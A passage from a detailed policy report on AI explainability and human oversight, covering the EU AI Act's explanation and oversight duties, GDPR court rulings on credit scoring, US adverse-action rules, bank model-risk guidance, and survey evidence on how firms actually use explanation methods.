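Under Article 26, the lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. A refused applicant can then ask for an explanation, and according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she is entitled to a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover products under Annex I, so a patient could not use it to ask about the CT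 tool.

It is unclear how much the system must have influenced a decision for Article 86 to apply. The article covers decisions the deployer makes "on the basis of" the output, whereas the Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" it. The preamble's wording would exclude an applicant whose officer treated the score as one factor among several. Preambles guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so the wider reading is better supported.

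How good the explanation must be is also unsettled. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. For example, "Our model assessed your finances, and your debts were too high" describes the system's role and a main element of the decision, but the applicant cannot tell from it that the lender has the wrong figure.

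### A start date of December 2027 or August 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in producing the technical standards that would help providers comply and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

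Systems already on the market before the deadline do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that first sells a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling it afterwards under this rule. This gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline and put off redesigning them. The preamble does not settle when retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design.

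It is unclear when people can first use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended Article 113, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones three sections of Chapter III, which cover classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not postponed, so it falls under the general date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Between those dates, an applicant refused a loan could argue that she already has the right, the lender could reply that no system is yet legally high-risk, and a court may have to decide.

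The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures that support this knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement in Article 26 still applies to high-risk systems, so a lender would need competent and trained overseers for its credit model.

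The rules may narrow further for products such as the CT tool. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs, instructions and oversight. The radiologist would be worse off only if medical device law gave her less information or less power to intervene.

### Who can see the records

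The 2026 amendment makes it easier for equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation. They can request it through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspects a lender of discrimination can therefore use this process to seek the lender's documentation even if the lender would rather not share it.

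The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has wider powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary. During an inspection, officials can copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

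A lender needs data on ethnicity to compare refusal rates between groups, but data protection law generally forbids organisations to process such data. The amendment also lets providers and deployers use it to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It also must not share the data with anyone else, which would make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the comparison.

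### Data protection law and the meaning of "solely"

A refused applicant in the EU can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, without waiting for the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

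Companies could avoid these duties if a human signature were enough to keep a decision from counting as "solely" automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the bureau how it had calculated the score, and it told her only in general terms, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

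The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also noted that, under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not count as the decision-maker, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

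The ruling makes records of how staff respond to scores important evidence. If a lender's officers overturn only one low score in a thousand, a lawyer can argue that the score determines the outcome. The lender has a much better case if they overturn one in ten and record sound reasons. But the Court set no threshold, and it was considering a score that one company supplied to another. If a lender calculated its own scores and had an officer confirm each refusal, a related question would be whether the officer really took part in the decision.

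Baum and Laux point out that the wording of Article 22 requires only that a human be present in the chain of decision. An officer who approves every refusal without thinking could satisfy that wording. European data protection regulators have read the article more strictly since 2018. Their guidance requires meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

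### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The Court of Justice addressed the explanation itself in February 2025, in a case about Dun and Bradstreet Austria, another credit bureau. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the bureau had automatically assessed the customer's finances as inadequate. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment. The bureau disclosed some information, but this suggested a good credit rating, which was hard to reconcile with the result.

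The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Either could be accurate and still leave the customer unable to check the data or contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

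This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The lender could tell its applicant that a debt of £11,000 instead of £18,000 would have changed the decision. She would see that the £18,000 figure is wrong, because she knows what she owes. An explanation to the affected person can expose an error that the officer has no reason to suspect. However, it helps her catch errors only in facts she knows better than the lender, and it reaches her after the refusal.

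A simple model fitted to the bureau's scores may not be enough, because the explanation has to describe what the bureau actually did. The Court did not discuss SHAP or LIME, so a company cannot assume that either is sufficient, particularly where different settings give different explanations.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The customer may never see the secret information, but an independent body sees it and can judge whether the explanation matches the calculation.

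The GDPR's right to an explanation is strongest for decisions that are automated in substance, as in the SCHUFA case. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI output, but only where no other EU law already provides the same right. If an officer is really involved in a refusal, it might therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR while the applicant still has a claim under Article 86.

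### The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell them that they can request those reasons. This applies whether an officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant.

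The lender's reasons must concern factors it actually considered, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the factor looks odd. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" can be sufficient, without saying how long would have been long enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

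The commentary also suggests two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant on each factor with people who only just qualified, or with the average of all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

These two comparisons can produce different lists of reasons. An applicant with a short credit history might fall far behind the average applicant on that factor but be similar to the people who only just qualified, because most of them also have short histories. Shapley values also depend on the reference that developers choose. The law allows some of this ambiguity, but it does not let a lender choose whichever reference gives the least embarrassing reasons.

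The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied the duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the agency's sample form if that item does not give the actual reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of her recent purchases, the lender could not give "insufficient income" as the reason, even if the form had no closer item. The circulars only interpret the law, so withdrawing them would not end a lender's duty to give specific reasons.

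The table applies the European and American standards to four things the lender could tell its applicant.

| What the lender tells her | EU, after Dun and Bradstreet Austria | United States, under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score." | Not enough | Not enough |
| The complete formula of the model | Not enough | Not enough unless it also states the principal reasons |
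| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | Probably too little, because it does not show how her data led to the result | Enough if this was a principal reason and no other is missing |
| "With a debt of £11,000 instead of £18,000, you would have received an offer." | Possibly enough | Enough only if debt was the sole principal reason |

The last row shows why one automatic letter may not work in both markets. A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and the factor it changes need not be the one that contributed most. In the earlier example, one search returned a change in income, although debt had contributed more points to the score.

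### Explainability in the rules for banks' models

Financial supervisors mainly want banks and insurers to stay solvent and manage their risks. A bank that misjudges its borrowers lends too much to people who will default, or holds too little capital against the losses. To prevent such errors, financial firms follow a set of rules for documenting, validating and monitoring their models, called model risk management.

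Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, yet much of what they required is hard to do without it:

- Boards and senior managers need to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them.
- Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators who did not build the model have to assess whether it is conceptually sound.
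- Under the US guidance, the staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results look wrong.

A scorecard can meet these requirements with a few pages of documentation. The developers of a deep neural network can state how they trained it and how well it performs, but they may be unable to state the logic behind a particular result. As early as 2001, the committee that sets international banking standards warned that a black box that staff do not understand gives no confidence in a bank's credit ratings.

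Supervisors also expect firms to rate each model's risk and examine the riskiest models most often and most closely. The rating depends partly on complexity, and UK guidance counts a lack of explainability as one source of complexity. A model that nobody can explain therefore gets a higher rating and is subject to more of the requirements it is least able to meet, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. Closer examination is still reasonable, because such a model's mistakes are hard to see, but extra validation cannot supply an explanation if no reliable one exists.

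Some requirements may conflict with accuracy. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital must show that the estimates are plausible and intuitive. The Dutch central bank and the markets regulator observed that an AI model can give a counterintuitive result and still estimate a bank's exposure better than a traditional model. Validators cannot accept every surprising result without giving up their check on the model, but rejecting them all would discard some of the improvements that justified using it.

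In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Supervisors differ on how firms should handle models from outside suppliers. The US guidance lets banks rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. Japan's guidance allows validation based on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm may not treat a model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. If supervisors applied this rule strictly, it would exclude most commercial language models.

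The guidelines barely address the people affected by a model's outputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want the rules to cover notices, simple explanations and complaint channels, which already appear in newer AI policies. Under Singapore's principles, for example, financial firms should let customers ask about AI decisions, appeal them and request a review.

Several of these rules were written before the models they now cover. As of September 2025, the main US guidance dated from April 2011, when it was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Under the Comptroller's 2021 handbook, which added AI, examiners check whether a bank's risk ratings take explainability into account. Canada's supervisor issued the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on May 1, 2027. The draft called for validators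 to ensure that the relevant people could understand a model. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

### When may a bank use a model it cannot fully explain?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say supervisors could require readable models, or sufficiently informative explanation methods, for critical decisions, but they do not propose a ban on models that are hard to explain. They think a strict rule could deprive banks of better risk estimates and customers of better services. They therefore want supervisors to recognise openly that a firm may sometimes have to trade explainability for performance.

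Their proposal would first require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by comparing the two under quite different conditions. Rudin similarly demands that anyone introducing a black box report how well readable models perform. If the simple model performs as well, the bank doesn't have to trade performance for readability and should use the simple model.

If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard. The waiver would be available only where the gap in explainability is limited, and the supervisor would take into account how risky the use is. A bank might obtain one for a model that prioritises calls to customers in arrears more easily than for one that refuses mortgages. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards:

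- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of its data
- human oversight
- circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations
- for the most consequential uses, readiness to stop using the model quickly if a serious flaw appears

Most of these safeguards work without an explanation. A circuit breaker that halts lending when refusals double in a day needs only a count of refusals. A human overseer, however, is supposed to make up for the missing explanation, even though its absence makes errors harder for her to recognise. Her oversight is a credible safeguard only if she has more than the score to check, such as the applicant's bank statements.

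Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat capital calculations separately because a bank saves money when its model produces a low estimate of risk. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or setting a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the total a bank calculates with its own models must be at least 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas once the floor is fully phased in.

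Suppose the standard formulas require €100 million of capital and the bank's model gives €60 million. The floor raises the requirement to €72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain, the bank would have to hold €85 million. The floor limits the damage if the model is wrong, whatever the reason for the error. It also reduces the bank's capital saving if the model is right, so a floor set too high would discourage banks from using the models that the proposal is meant to permit.

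Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise international guidance that suggests a more cautious option for insurance supervisors, in which an insurer could use complex models only to challenge and adjust traditional ones. The insurer would base its decision on a model that people can read, and staff could use disagreements between the two to identify cases or assumptions to examine.

### Green's objection and the case for Article 14

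*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) disputes the assumption behind all these regimes that adding a person makes the use of AI safer. It examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

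Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often do so in biased ways. His second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it can do harm, because the requirement gives a government permission to use a flawed or controversial algorithm. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge, and nobody has to show that the algorithm should be used at all. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee gets the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

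He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use for the decision in question and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead. If the evidence showed that officials could not catch the system's mistakes, the agency would have to change the plan or abandon it.

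Baum and Laux accept that a person who clicks "approve" on every case is not an overseer in any useful sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so a deployer who provides only such token oversight does not comply. On their reading, the overseer must be systematically prepared, able to monitor and intervene, and placed where intervention substantially reduces the risk.

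This answers Green only if someone can tell effective oversight from token oversight. Baum and Laux concede that a threshold is hard to set when there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or what share of correct outputs she may overturn. In the earlier calculation, the overseer who turned 50 errors into 115 could have had training, authority and a stop button, and on paper she would look the same as her colleague who reduced the errors to 29.

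Enforcement is also weaker than it would be under Green's scheme. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and no outside body has to confirm that overseers can catch the system's mistakes. The deployer is free to organise its own resources, although oversight depends heavily on its staffing and workload. A regulator could still ask both companies for evidence, such as the results of a test with planted errors. Article 14 will come close to what Green wants if regulators do this routinely, but his criticism will apply in full if they accept job descriptions and training certificates instead.

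Green's criticism applies especially to the waivers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, which would let a bank use a model it cannot adequately explain, partly on the grounds that a person oversees it. The bank would have to prove the model's superior performance, which partly addresses his criticism, but it would not have to prove that the oversight works.

### Overseeing the process instead of each output

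*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies, thought that checking individual outputs was inadequate for generative AI. They thought it more important for firms to retain responsibility for the whole process.

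Generative AI gives supervisors good reason to require that someone be responsible for the process. A credit model produces one score per applicant, but a language model can draft thousands of documents a day and may answer the same question differently. A reviewer who approves one draft learns little about the next. Responsibility for the process means that someone senior decides where the firm may use the system, what limits it has and when it must stop. That person needs records of many cases, which reviewability is meant to provide.

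According to the law firm Freshfields, the Financial Stability Board also expects firms, as sound practice, to match oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. A firm that cannot explain a system therefore has a reason to oversee it more closely. The Board distinguishes six forms of oversight, including human approval of every decision and arrangements in which people deal only with exceptions.

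None of this conflicts with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. But making someone responsible for a process can add as little oversight as having an officer sign each refusal. A director who is responsible for 10,000 decisions a week and never sees a sample of them is no more able to find an error than an officer who has 40 seconds for each decision. The refused applicant also still needs someone who can reopen her case.

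The European rules are even harder to apply to AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of responsibility between companies. Agents choose their own steps and tools, and their developers intend them to work largely without people, so duties that assume a human overseer fit them badly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, because that depends on the intended use. If the lender uses a general office agent to assess applicants' creditworthiness, that is a high-risk use the original provider did not intend. The Act can then treat the lender as the provider, with all the duties in the table, even though it may have no access to the model's training data or internal workings.

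## Why do organisations use explanations less than researchers study them?

A firm can satisfy some of these rules by calculating explanations that nobody uses. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that organisations often do this, discarding the explanations without changing what they do. They put much of the blame on researchers, who have kept inventing methods without first settling what the explanations are for.

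### How large is the gap?

Researchers' interest in explanations is easy to document. The review of 617 conference papers by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which found few user studies, also found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. A language model read the papers, and the team checked it by answering 25 of its questions themselves. They agreed with it on 22. That is good enough to support the finding that most papers propose new methods, but errors as frequent as these disagreements could considerably change a figure as low as 11%.

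Use of explanations is harder to measure, but it appears surprisingly high in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by how much they generally affect its predictions, and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

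However, these percentages count firms rather than AI systems. Large international banks had a median of 49 uses for AI, and a bank that explained only its credit model could still report using explanations. Not every use needs an explanation, since firms rated 62% of their uses as having a low impact.

A newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on October 26, 2026. According to the headline of Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 86% of firms now use AI. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. In 2024, 34% of firms claimed a complete understanding of their AI, but that question covered systems built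 in-house as well as bought ones, so the figures do not show that understanding has declined.

Both surveys have weaknesses. Only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, participation was voluntary, so firms with progress to report may have been more willing to answer.

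### Running a method and acting on its output

The 2024 survey did not report whether anyone acted on the explanations. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a year and its software draws a SHAP chart for each. Officers open 2,000 of the charts, check a figure against the applicant's documents in 150 cases, and reverse 30 refusals. A second lender's software draws 10,000 charts that nobody opens. Both lenders could truthfully tell a survey that they use Shapley values. Even the 30 reversals do not establish how much the charts helped, because the officers might have found some of those mistakes without them.

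Unopened charts can still be useful. The complaints handler needed the stored chart to learn what the officer could have noticed, and an American lender could use one to find the reasons it must give a refused applicant. But neither use helps an officer catch a mistake before the refusal is sent.

Moshkovitz and colleagues come closer to measuring what explanations achieve. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners how much an explanation method had helped them in a recent project. Fifteen said it had helped significantly, eleven said moderately, and one said not at all. These answers seem to conflict with the claim that explanations rarely influence real work. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to respond, and that in earlier research some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.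 Both caveats are reasonable, and they mean the survey can't show how often explanations go unused.

The survey's sample is also a limitation. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, so their answers describe research projects better than they describe banks or hospitals. The 34 exclude nine people who had used only readable models, seven of whom said that their method had helped significantly. This fits Rudin's case for readable models, but nine people are too few to establish much.

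The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as use. If running explanation software counts, British finance may have hardly any gap. The gap may be large if use means that someone checked or changed something because of an explanation, but nobody appears to have measured this across organisations.

### Researchers and firms work on different models

Part of the gap arises because researchers and organisations often work with different types of model. Only about one in six of the conference papers mainly studied models other than neural networks. Among British financial firms in 2024, gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all uses. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, came second with 10%. Most of the new papers were therefore of little use to a lender that used boosted trees.

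Researchers also tend to study different explanation methods from the ones practitioners use. The largest group of papers (31%) concerned concept-based explanations, which describe what a network does in terms of ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, instead of single pixels. Another 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Only 18% were about feature attribution or heat maps. Yet 24 of the 34 people in the practitioner survey had used feature attribution, while ten had used concept-based explanations and four mechanistic interpretability. LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods, are both about ten years old, so a firm that relies on them can disregard most of what conferences have published since.

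Some of this research was never meant for overseers. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise methods whose inventors promise to help particular people, but they exempt work that aims at a scientific understanding of neural networks. A study of how a network represents numbers can be worthwhile even if no bank uses it.

Firms are now changing their models too. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of the firms in the 2026 survey had deployed AI agents, although only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Research on neural networks may become more relevant to these firms, but the charts they drew for boosted trees do not apply to agents.

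### What has changed since 2020

In *Explainable machine learning in deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mainly served engineers who were debugging their own models. Engineers are well placed to use explanations because they understand the model, have the authority to change it and can run it again to test the change. If LIME shows an engineer that a classifier depends on the word "Posting" in message headers, she can remove the headers from the training data the same day. A loan officer who notices a similar problem can only overrule one decision and report the problem to someone else.

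Respondents to the 2026 practitioner survey aimed their explanations at a wider audience. Of the 34, 21 intended them for other machine learning specialists, 17 for experts in fields such as medicine, and ten for people without any expertise; respondents could name more than one group. Twenty wanted to increase trust, twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Debugging therefore remains common but is no longer the main purpose. The comparison with 2020 is loose, because Bhatt and colleagues studied organisations that had deployed explanations, while the newer survey drew mostly on academics. The explanations also may not have reached their intended audiences. Nearly half of the respondents (15) had found it difficult to explain the results to end users.

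Only three of the 34 named compliance with regulations as a goal. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. University researchers also have no financial supervisor to satisfy, so this result doesn't show that compliance matters little to banks. In finance, compliance may be one of the main reasons for calculating explanations.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed people in industry and academia about explanations of systems that process text. They found low satisfaction with current methods, gaps in people's understanding of the concepts, and difficulty in evaluating explanations. Most of the 34 respondents, by contrast, were content. The difference may be partly due to text, since scores for single words are harder to interpret than scores for income and debt.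 Interviews can show what people struggle with, but not how widespread the dissatisfaction is.

The audience has widened since 2020, at least in theory, and the software is common in finance. There is much less evidence that people other than developers use the results.

### Explanations without a user or an action

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents which obstacles they had met. They could choose several.

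| Obstacle | Respondents, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Checking the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 |
| Fitting the method into existing work or systems | 13 |
| Finding enough computing power or data | 10 |
| Choosing the method's settings | 9 |
| Choosing a method | 8 |
| Finding software that was ready to use | 4 |

These counts come from a small sample. The researchers believe that people struggle to communicate explanations because nobody decided at the outset who the explanations were for, but the counts don't establish this. Respondents ticked the problem without saying what had caused it, so poor training or a badly designed screen could also be the cause.

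The methods British firms use lend the diagnosis some support. A validator can use a general ranking of features to see whether the lender's model depends heavily on postcode, and can then ask the developers why. But the ranking is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't help the officer understand a particular refusal. A lender could give its validators what they need and its officers only the score, and still be counted in the survey's 72%.

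An explanation can also reach the right person without giving her anything she can act on. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already seen the lesion, and the map does not help her judge whether it is dangerous or what to do next. They argue that designers should specify what an explanation allows people to change, who may change it, and how the change reaches the model. A developer can retrain the model, but a doctor who wants to impose a safety rule on it may lack the authority, and then even a good explanation mainly frustrates her.

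The lender could apply this advice without any new method. It could link the debt bar to the applicant's statements, give officers a button to report suspicious patterns to the model's developers, and require the developers to answer. Nobody has shown that this would reduce errors, but it would at least leave a record of whether officers used the charts.

### Explanations that do not fit the work

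Even an explanation with a clear purpose has to suit the way people work. In her doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed research on experts such as doctors and social workers. She found that AI systems often disrupt their work, and that these experts reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task. Many find explanations frustrating and stop engaging with them. She also describes a growing divide between newer staff, who are comfortable with AI but know less about their field, and experienced staff, for whom the reverse is true.

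Experts reason differently under time pressure than when they have an hour to spare, and Simkute wants explanations to take account of this. Her framework matches the screen's design to the expert's skill, the risk and the time available. An officer with 40 seconds for each file might get one warning about the figure most worth checking, while a colleague investigating complaints could open the full chart.

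Simkute also studied scientists and the developers of their AI software, and concluded that experts need training and ongoing contact with developers before explanations can help them. Her evidence on rejected explanations comes mainly from other people's research. She developed the framework from the literature and from workshops with interface designers, and it still needs to be tested with experts at work.

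These problems are worse because there is no agreed test of an explanation's quality. Eight of the 34 practitioners had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. A manager who cannot tell whether a chart reflects the model has good reason not to let officers act on it. Some of the low use that researchers complain about may therefore be sensible caution.

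### What researchers and firms gain

Easily available methods have an advantage over well-tested ones. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 of the 34 practitioners said that it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 said that it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research, and eight mentioned an interface that was easy for end users. Together, the respondents had used 40 different methods. With so many methods and no accepted ranking, people understandably choose the one their colleagues use, but its popularity is not evidence that it suits an end user such as a loan officer.

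Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, from anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because of the time and expense. Moshkovitz and colleagues want conference reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a careful evaluation as a contribution in its own right. This would reward researchers for work that now looks like preparation for a new method.

They also consider the objection that practice often comes before theory. Deep learning advanced for years through trial and error, and explanation methods might do the same. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether accuracy on a shared test had improved. Explanation research has no comparable signal, they argue, so more trial and error may only add to the confusion. This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't show that definitions have to come first. Counting how many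 planted errors officers catch would provide a signal even without an agreed definition of explanation.

Firms regard opacity as a problem. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 79% of firms called transparency and explainability a constraint on their use of AI, though only 16% called it a large one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* lists model opacity and lack of explainability among the main AI risks that a global survey identified in 2026. But a firm can worry about opacity and still put performance first. When British firms rated the measures they use to monitor models, accuracy and related statistics were the most common, followed by operational efficiency. A manager with targets to meet on these measures has little to gain from an explanation that slows officers down.

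A survey from October 2026 points in the same direction, but it is weak evidence. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders would be willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, and the research company FT Longitude produced the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software to banks and benefit when banks worry about governance. Accepting this trade is not necessarily reckless, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow it in limited cases with safeguards.

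Some firms may avoid explanations because of what they would reveal. If the lender's charts showed that postcode had added points for many refused applicants, a lawyer could use them to argue that postcode stood in for race. The lender might then prefer not to calculate or keep the charts. Nobody appears to have measured how often such fears influence firms' decisions. SCHUFA cited trade secrets when it declined to explain a score in detail, which shows that a company may resist disclosure to outsiders, but not that it avoids explanations internally. The closest evidence is the resistance to record-keeping that Chappidi and colleagues found, but it concerns records rather than explanations, and the employees may have had other motives.

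### Can oversight replace explainability?

An organisation that finds explanations of little use might rely on human oversight alone. In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of 30 experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

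Some panellists valued explanations because they are useful to people other than the overseer. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW observed that they also help developers to debug systems and regulators to check compliance, and others stressed that people need them to challenge decisions. These reasons would hold even if no overseer benefited from an explanation. Another group argued that oversight itself depends on explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that people who have no insight into a system's reasoning end up approving its output without scrutiny.

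The experiments with people give Gupta's argument only limited support, because an explanation that makes every output look well founded can also lead an overseer to approve outputs without checking them. Gupta also warns against "explainability theater" and recommends comparing how often people reject outputs at work with how often they did so in testing. If officers rejected 8% of the model's recommendations in a trial and reject 1% a year later, the lender should find out whether the model has improved or the officers have stopped checking.

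A minority of the panel doubted that explanations are always possible. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", because the most advanced systems rival the human brain in complexity. This overstates the problem for a lender, which can choose an explainable model such as a scorecard or a small decision tree. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thinks that overseers need explanations, but that strong oversight and knowledge of the field have to suffice where none is available. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted organisations to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose, much as Moshkovitz and colleagues ask of researchers.

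The panel did not test these opinions. They also leave out a third possibility, giving overseers independent evidence about the case, such as the applicant's bank statements.

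## What do explanation and review cost, and what skills do they take?

A lender has to pay an officer for the several minutes it takes to check an applicant's bank statements against the lender's figures. Explanations and records also cost money, but each cost grows for different reasons.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Computation | Decisions explained, and model runs per explanation |
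| Storage | The size of each record, and how long the organisation keeps it |
| Engineering | Systems to connect, and changes to the model or the screens |
| Validation | Models, versions and explanation methods to test |
| Reviewers' time | Cases reviewed, and minutes per case |

### Two billion model runs or a hundred hours of work

Suppose a card company screens a million payments a day for fraud, and its explanation software runs the model 2,000 times to explain one score. Explaining every score takes two billion extra runs a day. If the model uses boosted trees and each run takes a twentieth of a millisecond, one processor would need about 28 hours, so two could finish within the day. If the model is a neural network that takes 50 milliseconds per run, the company would need about 1,160 processors running continuously.

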